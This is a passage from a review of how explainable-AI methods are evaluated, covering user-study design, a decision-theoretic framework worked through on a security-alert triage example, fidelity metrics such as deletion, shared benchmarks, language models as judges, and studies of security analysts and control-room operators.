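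A further group can receive placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no information about the model's reasons. This shows whether people are responding to the content or just to having something to read. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to guess whether songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest. Half then saw an AI's predictions, and half saw predictions with invented reasons. Before seeing any predictions, the second group had scored 70% and the first 63%. That difference was due to chance, but researchers who hadn't collected those first answers could have credited it to the explanations.

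Researchers must also choose how to assign people. In a between-subjects design, each analyst works either with explanations or without them. In a within-subjects design, each analyst does both, so researchers can compare each analyst's results across the two conditions and need fewer analysts. However, analysts may apply what they learned from the explanations when they later judge alerts without them. *CoAX* (2026) avoided this by never putting the condition without explanations in the second session. When a study compares styles of explanation, people may also stick to the first style they learn, so *Comparables XAI* (2026) gave each person only one.

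In a within-subjects study, half the analysts should see each alert with its explanation and half without, so that neither condition gets the easier alerts. The order should be random because people improve with practice and later tire. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, a study of risk decisions such as fraud and credit, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) found that participants worked faster as they reviewed more cases. The researchers compared eight versions of SHAP against a condition with no explanation, keeping the screen layout the same throughout. The participants made 3,735 decisions, but only five of the 37 were professional fraud analysts.

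The AI's error rate should be realistic, as the 73% threshold in the worked example shows. Spillner and colleagues fixed their AI's accuracy at 50%, which suits a test of whether people notice bad advice but not an estimate of how much good advice helps. If an AI is wrong only once in 500 alerts, though, an analyst who handles 100 will probably never see an error, and researchers can't measure over-reliance. They can add extra errors, measure acceptance separately for right and wrong outputs, and weight the two rates by the real error rate. The result is only approximate because analysts who see many errors probably become more suspicious.

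Participants also need to know what counts as a good decision. Two analysts may sensibly make different choices if nobody tells them how common attacks are or how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) found in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that 39 of 46 recent studies drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision.

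Finally, the analysis must allow for repeated cases. If 20 analysts each judge the same 50 alerts, the 1,000 decisions are not independent, since a skilled analyst will do well on most alerts and most analysts will do badly on a hard one. A mixed-effects model estimates these differences along with the effect of the explanation:

log-odds of a correct decision = β₀ + β₁ × explanation + analyst's skill + alert's ease

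"Explanation" is 1 if the analyst saw one and 0 otherwise. The odds are the number of correct decisions divided by the number of wrong ones. In the worked example, they rise from 76/24 to 80/20, a ratio of 1.26. In this model, e^β₁ is the corresponding ratio for the same analyst and alert.

Researchers can study reliance by modelling whether people accept an output, then testing whether explanations affect acceptance differently when the output is right than when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) used this approach and found no measurable difference. It therefore warns against reading its small overall improvement as evidence that explanations helped people recognise bad advice.

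### How much an explanation could help

If explanations improve analysts' decisions only a little, the explanations may be poor, or there may have been little room for improvement. Guo, Ustun and Hullman distinguish these possibilities by calculating how well an ideal reasoner could have done.

The framework starts from a decision task with four parts: the actions the person can take, the possible states of the world, the prior probability of each state, and a utility function that scores each action in each state. Researchers then need to know how the signal, which is the information available to the person, relates to the state. The signal can include the input's features, the AI's output and the explanation.

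The ideal reasoner knows all these probabilities, updates them correctly for each case and picks the action with the highest expected score. For a signal V, its average score is the rational benchmark:

R(V) = average over v of [ highest expected score of any action, given v ]

The rational baseline, R(∅), is the ideal reasoner's score when it knows only the prior probabilities and so must treat every case the same way.

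For example, suppose the model has raised 100 alerts about logins, and 10 are real attacks. An analyst loses 5 points for closing an attack and 1 point for escalating harmless activity. The useful information is whether the address is new to the account and, if so, whether the company's calendar shows that the employee is travelling. The last two columns show what analysts do without an explanation (all the numbers are invented):

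| Kind of alert | Alerts | Attacks | Alerts escalated | Attacks escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar address | 60 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| New address, employee travelling | 25 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| New address, employee not travelling | 15 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 30 | 7 |

The analysts escalate 23 harmless alerts and miss 3 attacks, so they score −23 − 15 = −38. The explanation under test tells them whether a new address pushed the model's score up. An ideal reasoner would get these scores from different information:

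| What the ideal reasoner knows | Best policy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only that 10 in 100 alerts are attacks | Close everything | −50 |
| The analysts' decisions | Do what they did | −38 |
| The explanation | Escalate every new address | −36 |
| The analysts' decisions and the explanation | Escalate a new address if the analyst did | −30 |
| The address and the calendar | Escalate a new address if the employee is not travelling | −17 |

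Even the best policy misses two attacks, but closing those alerts was still the right decision given what anyone could have known. For this reason, Hullman, Kale and Hartline want researchers to judge people against the best use of the information they had, not only against the outcome.

The framework defines three values. The theoretic value is the benchmark with all the features minus the baseline (−17 − (−50) = 33 points). This is the most an ideal reasoner could gain from looking at individual alerts, and it does not depend on the explanation. These 33 points have two parts. The independent value is the 14 points gained from the explanation alone (from −50 to −36). The contextual value is the other 19 points, which come from the calendar. The explanation does not mention the calendar, so much of the possible benefit depends on whether "new address" prompts the analyst to check if the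 employee is away.

The human-complementary value is what remains after subtracting what analysts already achieve, which is −17 − (−38) = 21 points. Of these, 8 come directly from the explanation and the other 13 again come from the calendar.

The behavioural value is the improvement that the explanation causes, which only a randomised comparison can measure. Suppose analysts with the explanation escalate 29 alerts, including 8 attacks. They score −21 − 10 = −31, so the behavioural value is 7 points, a third of the possible improvement. The obvious next step towards the rest is to put the travel calendar beside the alert.

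In her blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman recommends checking the first two values before running a trial. Checking the first requires cases with known outcomes, and checking the second also requires decisions people made without explanations. If either value is small, the trial would probably find little effect, however good the explanation was.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

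One result of the framework sounds like an argument against the whole field. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that an explanation computed from the input and the output adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. If x is the input and ŷ the output, the system computes the explanation z from them, so x and ŷ completely determine z. Learning z therefore cannot change the probability that the alert is an attack:

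P(attack | x, ŷ, z) = P(attack | x, ŷ)

If the probabilities stay the same, so do the best action and the average score. The output also adds no information, since the model computed it from x. In the triage example, an ideal reasoner would already have seen in the log that the address was new.

So if such an explanation helps, it is because people are not ideal reasoners. An analyst may overlook the address among 200 log lines, or see everything and still choose badly under pressure. An explanation can make the relevant fact easier to find or help the analyst judge whether the output is likely to be right. But someone who doesn't know how addresses relate to attacks has no basis for judging an attribution, and could benefit only from an explanation that directly stated something about the case, such as the probability that the output is correct.

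The proof assumes that the person has all of the model's inputs, but operators often don't. If the model used records that the analyst's screen does not show, an explanation that revealed them would give even an ideal reasoner new information.

The framework is also relevant to a dispute about what makes explanations useful. Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation is useful only if it lets people check whether the AI's recommendation is correct. Guo, Ustun and Hullman disagree and say an explanation can also help by directing people to information of their own. In the triage example, "new address" does not verify the recommendation, since 31 of the 40 alerts with new addresses are harmless, but it helps if it prompts the analyst to open the calendar.

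### Estimates from real data

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied the framework to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. On their own, people had used little of the available information, so they had plenty of room to improve. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7. The uncertainty ranges for real and random highlighting overlap (7 to 13 points and 3 to 10), so much of the benefit may have had nothing to do with what influenced the model.

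In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already captured, and their effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say their analysis would have predicted this failure. That is plausible, but they did the analysis after the results were known, and two experiments are a small test of a predictive method.

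Their other two demonstrations had no human participants. The first used chest X-rays, and its "human" decisions came from a rule applied to radiologists' reports. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score. Similar past cases were more informative on their own than SHAP or LIME, but all the explanations carried much less information than the full patient data. In the second, a language model acted as an auditor deciding whether another model had been trained on toxic comments. Descriptions of the five most important features inside that other model improved the auditor's accuracy by 4 points, well short of what the information allowed.

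These estimates also depend on how cases are grouped. No two X-rays are identical, so an ideal reasoner working from the raw data could memorise every case and appear perfect. Guo, Ustun and Hullman group similar cases and check that the resulting policy also works on cases it has not seen. Security logs would need the same treatment, and the benchmark could be very uncertain because there are few confirmed attacks to learn from.

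### When nobody knows the right answer

The most serious practical objection is that a security centre often cannot tell which decisions were correct. If an analyst closes an alert and nobody looks at it again, a missed attack counts as a success. Hullman, Kale and Hartline accept that their approach requires a known outcome for every case in the experiment. Researchers can use old alerts that investigators have resolved, or attacks staged by a test team. But investigators mostly resolve alerts that someone escalated, so the sample will contain few of the attacks that everyone overlooked, and staged attacks may be easier to spot than real ones.

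Operators may also know things that no record contains, such as a colleague's habit of working at night. Under the framework, if an ideal reasoner does better with the records and the operators' decisions than with the records alone, the operators must know something that isn't in the records, and the higher score becomes the benchmark.

Utilities are uncertain too, since few managers could say how many wasted escalations are as bad as one missed attack, but sometimes they don't need to. In the triage example, analysts with the explanation missed 2 attacks instead of 3 and escalated 21 harmless alerts instead of 23, so the explanation helped however the two errors are weighted. If they had instead caught one more attack but escalated 12 more harmless alerts, the explanation would have helped only if a missed attack was worse than 12 wasted escalations. A manager may be able to judge that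 without knowing the exact ratio.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman generalise this reasoning. With two actions and two states, the relative harm of the two errors matters only because it sets the probability of attack at which the analyst should switch from closing to escalating. If missing an attack is five times as bad as escalating needlessly, that threshold is 1/6. Researchers can calculate an explanation's value at many thresholds and report the lowest. Across all possible thresholds, the lowest value will often be zero, because most signals wouldn't change the decision of someone who escalates at the slightest possibility of an attack. The method is more informative if the centre first rules out thresholds it would never use.

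Some benefits may not appear in the score. A reader of Hullman's post pointed out that a radiologist who is responsible for mistakes may refuse to use an accurate system that gives no reasons. An explanation that persuaded the radiologist to use the system could be worthwhile even if it led to slightly worse decisions than using the system without an explanation. An experiment in which everyone has to use the system cannot detect that benefit. To measure it, researchers would have to let operators choose whether to use the system and compare the decisions of everyone offered it, including those who declined.

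## The third view: score the explanation without people

A program can check what the language model's paragraph says about the phone code by removing the code from the record and running the scoring model again. If the score goes up, the code had been counting against an attack, and the paragraph is wrong about the scoring model. Analysts' ratings would not reveal this mistake. A trial with real alerts might not either, since analysts who believed the paragraph would still escalate the alert.

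*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) made this argument about image recognition, where researchers often checked whether an explanation highlighted the object that a person would point to. If a model recognises cows by the grass around them, an explanation that correctly highlights the grass would fail this check, and one that wrongly highlights the cow would pass. Petsiuk and colleagues concluded that a test of fidelity should leave people out.

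A team can also score ten explanation methods on thousands of old alerts without taking analysts off shift, and another team with the same data, model and settings should get the same numbers. Computed scores are useful even to researchers who prefer studies with people. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends checking fidelity before a study so that unfaithful explanations don't mislead the participants. It found that most studies do not check fidelity thoroughly.

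### Deletion

Deletion is the best-known measure of fidelity. Researchers remove the inputs one at a time in the explanation's order of importance, starting with the highest ranked, and record the model's score after each removal. The score should fall quickly if the model relied on the highest-ranked inputs.

Suppose a simpler model has only four inputs and scores the clerk's alert 0.9. The explanation ranks the failed logins first, then the transfer, the new address and the time of night. The table compares this order with its reverse (the numbers are invented):

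| Inputs removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, explanation's order | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Score, reverse order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The usual summary is the area under the curve of these scores, with the horizontal axis running from 0 (nothing removed) to 1 (everything removed). If there are d inputs and f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) is the model's score after k removals, then

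deletion area = (1/d) × sum over k = 1 to d of [f(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) + f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] / 2

The explanation's order gives (0.70 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15)/4 = 0.375. The reverse order gives (0.85 + 0.75 + 0.55 + 0.25)/4 = 0.6. Lower is better, so the explanation's order better describes what the model relied on.

An area of 0.375 is hard to interpret on its own because some models' scores drop sharply no matter which inputs researchers remove, which gives every explanation a low area. Researchers therefore often compare it with the area they get by removing inputs in a random order. Many also report a companion measure called insertion, which starts from an empty input and adds the most important inputs first, so a high area is good.

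Studies also use the name "deletion" for different calculations. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) describes a variant that removes the least important inputs first, so a high area is good. In *EvalAttAI* (2023), deletion is the fall in a model's accuracy over a set of images. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020), it is the fall in similarity between the model's original detection and its new output.

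Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, who audited versions of SHAP with fraud analysts, measured how uncertain the model becomes:

deletion = 1 − (1/d) × sum over k = 1 to d of [H(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − H(x⁽⁰⁾)] / [H(x⁽ᵈ⁾) − H(x⁽⁰⁾)]

Here H is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is highest when the score is 0.5 and falls as the score approaches 0 or 1. A score of 0.1 is as confident a prediction as a score of 0.9, so the two have the same entropy. This makes the denominator zero in the worked example, so this version is undefined there. It makes more sense for a model whose score ends up near 0.5 when given no information. Two papers that report "deletion" may therefore not be comparable, even if they use the same data.

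### Sensitivity and sparsity

If two alerts are almost identical but their explanations differ, an analyst may waste time looking for a difference that isn't there. Sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues define it as

sensitivity = ‖φ(x + ε) − φ(x)‖₂ / ( |f(x + ε) − f(x)| + δ )

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions, ε is the small change to the input, δ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero, and ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squares. Dividing by the change in the model's score adjusts for cases where the model itself reacts sharply. Lower values of the metric are better.

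Suppose the clerk had copied 4.3 gigabytes instead of 4.2, and the score had been 0.91 instead of 0.90. With δ = 0.01, the denominator is 0.02. If the transfer's attribution rises from 0.20 to 0.21 and the others stay the same, the sensitivity is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. But if it rises to 0.30 while the attribution for the failed logins falls from 0.40 to 0.31, the sensitivity is √(0.10² + 0.09²)/0.02, or about 6.7.

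Sparsity measures how far an explanation concentrates on a few inputs:

sparsity = ‖φ(x)‖₁ / ‖φ(x)‖₂

The numerator is the sum of the attributions, ignoring their signs. A lower ratio means a sparser explanation. The ratio is 1 if one input gets all the credit and √d if all d inputs get equal shares. For attributions of 0.40, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, it is 0.80/0.47 = 1.70, out of a maximum of 2. With 200 inputs the maximum would be about 14, so ratios are not comparable between models with different numbers of inputs. Researchers usually assume that sparser explanations are easier to read, but the ratio does not measure readability.

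Neither measure tests fidelity. An explanation that gave the time of night 0.8 and everything else 0 for every alert would get perfect scores on both. Deletion would expose it, because removing the time of night lowers the model's score only from 0.9 to 0.8.

### Objections to removing inputs

A model requires a value for every input, so a program that "removes" an input has to substitute another value. Changing eleven failed logins to zero produces an ordinary record, but changing a transfer's size to zero produces one that could never occur. The training data contained nothing like it, so the model's score may fall because the record is strange rather than because evidence is missing.

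Petsiuk and colleagues recognised this problem when they proposed the test. They noted that if a program adds an oval piece of a picture to a plain background, the model may see a balloon. For insertion, they started from a blurred picture, which reduces the problem. For deletion, they kept plain patches because a good model can often fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that the results of both tests depend on such choices.

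*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) defends deletion on the grounds that it starts from the real image and stays closer to it than insertion, which starts from a black one. This is reasonable for an image with thousands of pixels, but when a record has only four inputs, the first removal already replaces a quarter of it.

Another reply is to retrain the model. *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes plans to add Hooker and colleagues' ROAR (remove and retrain) to its benchmark. Researchers remove the highest-ranked inputs from both the training data and the test records, then train a new model and test it on those records. But the analyst still works with the old model. If failed logins and new addresses usually occur together, the new model may do almost as well without one of them, which would make that input look unimportant even if the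 old model relied on it.

Researchers can avoid removing inputs if they already know the correct explanation. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) constructs such cases for images, tables and time series. However, a model may not use the inputs its designers intended. In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) describe data in which the right answer depends on inputs A and B, but C and D are closely correlated with A and B. A model can be accurate using only C and D, and a correct explanation of that model will score badly. Agarwal and colleagues solve this by making all the inputs independent, which guarantees that an accurate model uses the intended inputs. The inputs in security logs are not independent, since one intruder may well produce failed logins, a new address and a large transfer together.

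Critics also point out that the measures rank explanations differently. According to *Making Sense of Dependence*, deletion gives better scores to explanations that sharply identify a few important regions of an image, while insertion gives better scores to more spread-out ones. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that no version of SHAP was best on every measure. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) also found a conflict between deletion and another desirable property of explanations, but argues that this does not show deletion is wrong, because showing that would require an independent source of the correct explanation. This is a fair reply, but a team choosing an explanation for its analysts still has to decide which measure to follow.

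Some disagreements may arise because explanations answer different questions. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and find that existing fidelity measures mostly neglect the second kind of question. They propose four new measures for it. An analyst may well ask the second kind of question, such as why the model flagged activity as a possible intrusion rather than a backup job.

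Finally, *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) shows that a developer can build an explanation to do well on the test. With four inputs, a program could try all 24 orders and display the one with the lowest deletion area, but a low area does not guarantee that the explanation would help an analyst.

### Shared software and benchmarks

OpenXAI is a software package and a benchmark. It contains seven real datasets, on subjects such as credit, income and heart disease, and a generator of artificial data. For each dataset it supplies two trained models, a logistic regression and a neural network. It compares six attribution methods, including SHAP and LIME, against random numbers. It has eight measures of fidelity and three of stability, the opposite of sensitivity. It also checks whether explanations are equally good for different groups, such as men and women.

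In the benchmark's results for one credit dataset, three methods based on the model's gradient matched the "correct" ranking of inputs perfectly, while SHAP's rank correlation with it was 0.29. (A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.) The model was a logistic regression, whose gradient is proportional to its coefficients. The benchmark takes those coefficients as the correct explanation, so the three methods were guaranteed a perfect match. SHAP also takes into account how unusual each value is. For the clerk's alert, a coefficient would show how much each failed login counts in general, while SHAP would show how much these eleven counted, which an analyst might prefer to know.

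Quantus is a toolkit by Hedström and colleagues. Agarwal and colleagues describe it as supplying measures without focusing on comparisons between explanation methods. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists its six groups of measures:

- faithfulness, which includes deletion
- robustness, which includes sensitivity
- localisation, or whether the explanation highlights the region that people marked as correct
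- complexity, which includes sparsity
- randomisation, or whether the explanation changes when researchers scramble the model
- axiomatic measures, which test mathematical properties such as adding up to the model's score

*XAI-Units* (2025), another benchmark, works like a set of software tests. Its developers built small models whose behaviour they know exactly, so a user can check whether an explanation method describes each one correctly.

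Canha and colleagues (2025), in *A Functionally-Grounded Benchmark Framework for XAI Methods*, address the confusion over names. They reviewed the literature, formally defined the properties that a program can measure, arranged them in a hierarchy and applied the resulting framework to LIME and SHAP. *Unifying VXAI*, another review, sorted the measures in 362 publications into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, add that many explanation methods were designed for images and text, and that it is unclear how well the existing tests suit tabular data, which many operators' models use.

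None of these resources measures whether a reader understood the explanation, made a better decision or saved time. Even OpenXAI's fairness checks concern the people described in the data, not the people who read the explanations. Canha and colleagues put the properties that require human participants in a separate category, and *XAI-Units* acknowledges that it is limited to technical evaluation.

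### Predicting people's ratings

Some researchers try to fill this gap by predicting how people would rate an explanation. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset and a score, both called PASTA, for explanations of image classifiers. Twenty-four people answered six questions to rate explanations from 20 methods, giving 633,000 ratings in total. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the ratings from the explanations.

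They tested it on images and methods it had not seen in training, measuring agreement with a weighted kappa. The best version reached 0.47 on whether the explanation matched how the person would have explained the image, and 0.24 on whether it was easy to understand. Individual people reached 0.85 and 0.73. The human figures are probably slightly too high, because they compare one person's rating with the most common of five, presumably including that person's own. Even so, the score is a poor guide to whether an explanation is easy to understand.

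The PASTA score can also reward unfaithful explanations. When Kazmierczak and colleagues adjusted an explanation method to maximise only this score, it started to "hallucinate zones of interest" in the images and leave out others. They therefore recommend combining the score with a measure of fidelity.

A score for one kind of data might do better. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) notes that PASTA uses only 25 explanations from each dataset. It collected 1,050 annotations for a single dataset to train a system that rejects poor explanations, and it considers fidelity as well as human judgement. A security centre could do the same for its own alerts, but its analysts would have to supply the ratings.

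### Language models as judges and participants

A language model can rate explanations without any such training. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations on eight qualities while playing one of four roles, such as a manager or an end user. To check the ratings, they recruited 48 people online to rate explanations of predictions about one telephone customer. Across four text explanations and eight qualities, the model's average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with people's.

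This result is weaker than it sounds, because if people and the model both find explanations in general clearer than they are actionable, their ratings will correlate even if they disagree about which explanation is best. For single qualities, the correlations ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability, with 0.39 for clarity. Someone choosing between explanations needs these figures, but each comes from only four explanations. Two random rankings of four items match perfectly one time in 24. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues describe the figures as exploratory.

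Like an analyst, a judge that only reads an explanation cannot check it against the model. GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings were almost unrelated to a deletion measure (−0.13), although they rose with stability (up to 0.75). The explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variation in these ratings. Since the prompt named the method, GPT-5.4 may partly have been rating SHAP's reputation.

Other researchers give language models the participants' tasks, as *ConSim* does with forward simulation. In an early test, *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) used seven language models to repeat a study of causal and counterfactual explanations. The best two reproduced six of the study's nine statistical conclusions. All the models did best at predicting the AI's output and worst on questions about confidence.

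*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested 14 newer models on adapted versions of five studies. It checked only whether the models ranked the types of explanation as people had, because rankings can be right when the scores are wrong. In one study, people learned to judge blood alcohol levels. They answered 63.6% of test questions correctly after seeing counterfactual explanations and 61.4% after causal ones. Language models could score 20 points higher with both and still rank them correctly. The ranking stays correct as long as the models' errors for the two types differ by less than the 2.2-point gap.

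The average rank correlation was 0.65, with an uncertainty range of 0.54 to 0.67. Averages for individual studies ranged from 0.51 to 0.76. Three of the studies compared only three conditions, so a correlation of 0.5 in those studies means the model swapped two neighbouring conditions in the ranking. In the study closest to professional work, healthcare staff had used explanations to improve a model's training data. The average there was 0.57, but two recent Claude models scored −0.50. Kenny and colleagues point out that the differences between the human groups in that study were small, which makes the ranking fragile.

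The average also leaves out part of the reliance study, which had one task about people's incomes and one about short biographies. The language models did so well on the biographies without help that explanations had little room to improve their results, and Kenny and colleagues left that task out of the main analysis. The same could happen in a security study if the language model can already triage alerts well by itself. Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulated participants alongside other measures, for example to choose which explanations to test on people.

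## What engineers and administrators say they need

To find out what operators want from an explanation, researchers have shown prototypes to security analysts, control-room staff and on-call engineers and asked for their opinions. The answers bear on a practical dispute about whether a company can build and test one well-designed explanation for everybody, or has to build several for different roles or steps of a job and decide who sees which.

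### Security analysts

Rastogi and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. Over three months they collected 248 survey responses and interviewed 24 people (nine analysts at tier 1, eleven at tier 2 and four at tier 3). The participants worked on four continents and had one to seven years' experience. The survey included pictures of two dashboards with attributions, confidence scores and attack timelines. Some interviewees also judged explanations a language model had written for realistic alerts.

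Most interviewees cared more about what to do than how the model worked. "What I need most are straightforward next steps," one said about triage. Interviewees looked first for recommended actions and signs of an attack, such as a known malicious domain. They rarely mentioned using detailed attribution charts or uncertainty figures during live work.

They also wanted context. One manager said a confidence percentage would mean more with information about how the system had produced it. Another participant complained that a popular detection product lacked "the organizational perspective", which would include the user's job and normal behaviour. For the clerk's alert, this context would include how much the clerk usually copies and whether the clerk is travelling. Even a better version of SHAP could not supply these facts if the model never used them.

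Analysts also think about several alerts at once, while most explanations cover only one. For example, they have to work out whether a phishing email and a later misuse of administrator rights belong to the same attack, and they liked the idea of a timeline that connects the two.

Rastogi and colleagues conclude that needs differ by tier. Tier-1 analysts favoured short summaries and recommended actions, tier-2 analysts wanted explanations that linked events across systems, and tier-3 analysts wanted information about the model's internals and uncertainty. The tier-3 finding rests on four people. Several participants with at least three years in the job had little use for basic attack descriptions, though they thought newcomers would value them. If senior analysts tend to work at the higher tiers, the interviews cannot separate the effects of tier and experience.

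Rastogi and colleagues publish no percentages for what the 248 survey respondents preferred, so the survey adds less than its size suggests. The findings rest on quotations from the interviews, and the researchers recruited partly by asking participants to pass on the invitation. Participants were willing to accept output from a less accurate system if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This could be a sensible trade or over-reliance, so the finding is less encouraging than the researchers make it sound.

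### CORTEX and its evidence

From these interviews, Rastogi and colleagues developed a proposed design called CORTEX, which adjusts the explanation to the analyst's tier, the severity of the alert and the stage of the work. One component stores each analyst's tier and permissions. Another fetches threat intelligence and past incidents, and a third assembles the explanation in layers. The last records which panels analysts open and changes the default display accordingly. For the clerk's alert, the layers might look like this:

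| Analyst | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | "Eleven failed logins, then a success from a new address and a 4.2-gigabyte transfer. Lock the account and escalate." |
| Tier 2 | A timeline of the logins and the transfer, other machines the address contacted, and matches with known attacks |
| Tier 3 | The feature attributions, the model's version and the data used to train it |

This follows what the interviewees asked for, but it gives the tier-1 analyst, who decides whether to close the alert, a firm recommendation with the least information for checking it. Rastogi and colleagues themselves warn that tier-1 analysts might put blind faith in an authoritative explanation they do not fully understand.

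The case for limiting detail also relies on what they call the Trust–Explainability curve. It shows trust rising as an explanation becomes more detailed, then falling once there is too much detail. Nobody tested this by giving analysts different amounts of detail. Instead, the researchers labelled interview statements by how much trust they expressed and how complex an explanation they described. They converted the labels to scores and averaged the trust scores at each level of complexity. The 20 scores they publish have these averages:

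| Complexity of the explanation | Statements | Average trust, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 4.75 |
| Medium | 10 | 6.5 |
| High | 6 | 8.3 |

The published scores do not support a curve in which trust eventually falls, because trust keeps rising with complexity. The full set might show a fall, since only a selection was published, and some interviewees did say that they skip long explanations. The scores also don't separate the amount of detail from its content, since three of the six "high complexity" statements praise recommended actions, which can be very short.

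Whether CORTEX speeds up triage is similarly uncertain. Rastogi and colleagues report that analysts who triaged ten alerts took an average of 3.3 minutes with CORTEX and 4.1 minutes with basic explanations. Workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire fell by 18%, and analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%. These would be the study's most valuable results, but the researchers do not state how many analysts took part, how they assigned them to the two interfaces, or how many alerts the analysts judged correctly. An analyst who trusts a confident mistake also scores a match, so a higher match rate does not necessarily mean that analysts judged the model better. The figures justify a proper trial of CORTEX, but they are not evidence that it works.

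### Optical networks

Rezaei and colleagues say their measures reflect the perspective of network engineers, but both raters were XAI researchers. The raters judged texts about 40 predictions of signal quality. For each prediction, a language model wrote one text from a plain prompt with SHAP values and another from a longer prompt that added figures for how pairs of inputs interact, detailed instructions and a request for practical advice. The raters worked separately and did not know which prompt had produced which text.

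| Measure | Plain prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| In scope | 88.8% | 95.0% |
| Usefulness, 0 to 5 | 3.77 | 4.38 |

Rezaei and colleagues describe the gain in usefulness as 12.2%, which is the difference of 0.61 divided by the five points of the scale. Relative to the plain prompt's score of 3.77, the gain is about 16%. Either figure is defensible, but a reader who compares it with a percentage from another study needs to know which calculation each team used.

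The difference in correctness is negligible. Two raters judged 40 texts per prompt, so 97.5% is 78 of 80 ratings and 96.3% is 77. The raters agreed on 38 of the longer prompt's 40 texts (95%). That prompt received only two "incorrect" ratings, so there must have been one on each of the two texts where the raters disagreed. The raters therefore never both rated the same text incorrect, and kappa would be about zero.

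The gain in usefulness is larger, but "useful" here meant that the text helped the rater understand the model's behaviour. An engineer who has to accept or override a rejected light path needs more than that. The average also leaves out any text the rater had judged incorrect, yet the standard deviations were still about 1.4 and 1.5. With an average of 4.38, a spread that wide means most ratings were close to 5 and a few were close to 0. The average hides those few texts, which might matter most to an engineer.

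The longer prompt changed several things at once, so the study cannot show how much the interaction figures contributed. None of the raters were working engineers, so it also cannot show whether engineers would want the same text as researchers, or a different one for each task.

### Control rooms in mining and paper

The EXPLAIN project, a European programme on explainable AI for industry that ran from 2022 to 2025, tested its prototypes on operators. *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the methods, and *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024) reports the interviews. Both papers cover the same 14 control-room operators, eight from copper mining and six from paper-pulp production. The mining model forecast the results of flotation, which separates copper from ore, and the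 pulp model forecast Kappa, a measure of how well the pulping has gone.

The dashboard showed the forecast, the accuracy of past forecasts, a matrix of how important each sensor was to the model, and the sensors' readings over time. The researchers asked operators to describe what they saw before anyone explained it. Most thought the model itself adjusted the important inputs to improve the results, and a few thought it could control the plant. Some mistook the ranges that showed past accuracy for limits the plant should stay within.

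Most operators did not understand the importance matrix at first glance. Those who knew less about AI often read importance as cause, so they could not see why Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa. Kappa's current value is often a good guide to its next one, but an operator who wants to know why Kappa is changing learns nothing from that. The matrix did help operators choose which sensors to examine first.

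Brorsson and colleagues then ran a forward simulation test, in which participants had to predict a forecast hidden under a sheet of paper. Only four participants relied on the explanations as intended, two of seven in pulp and two of six in mining, though these totals do not match the group sizes the researchers report elsewhere. The others predicted from the sensors they watch every day, so their answers were poor evidence that they understood the model.

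In the test, all eight mining operators had trouble finding the information they needed. After several follow-up questions, the researchers learned that the dashboard was missing sensors the operators normally use.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that feature importance alone is not enough. Operators wanted to plot several sensors on one graph and compare them, as they do in their existing control system. The researchers also suggest that operators can judge a forecast better if the explanation includes the variables they consider essential, even ones that do not match what the model relies on. This is good advice if the dashboard presents those variables as extra information about the plant. Presenting them as the model's reasons would make the explanation unfaithful, and operators might trust the forecast because they wrongly believe the model used those variables.

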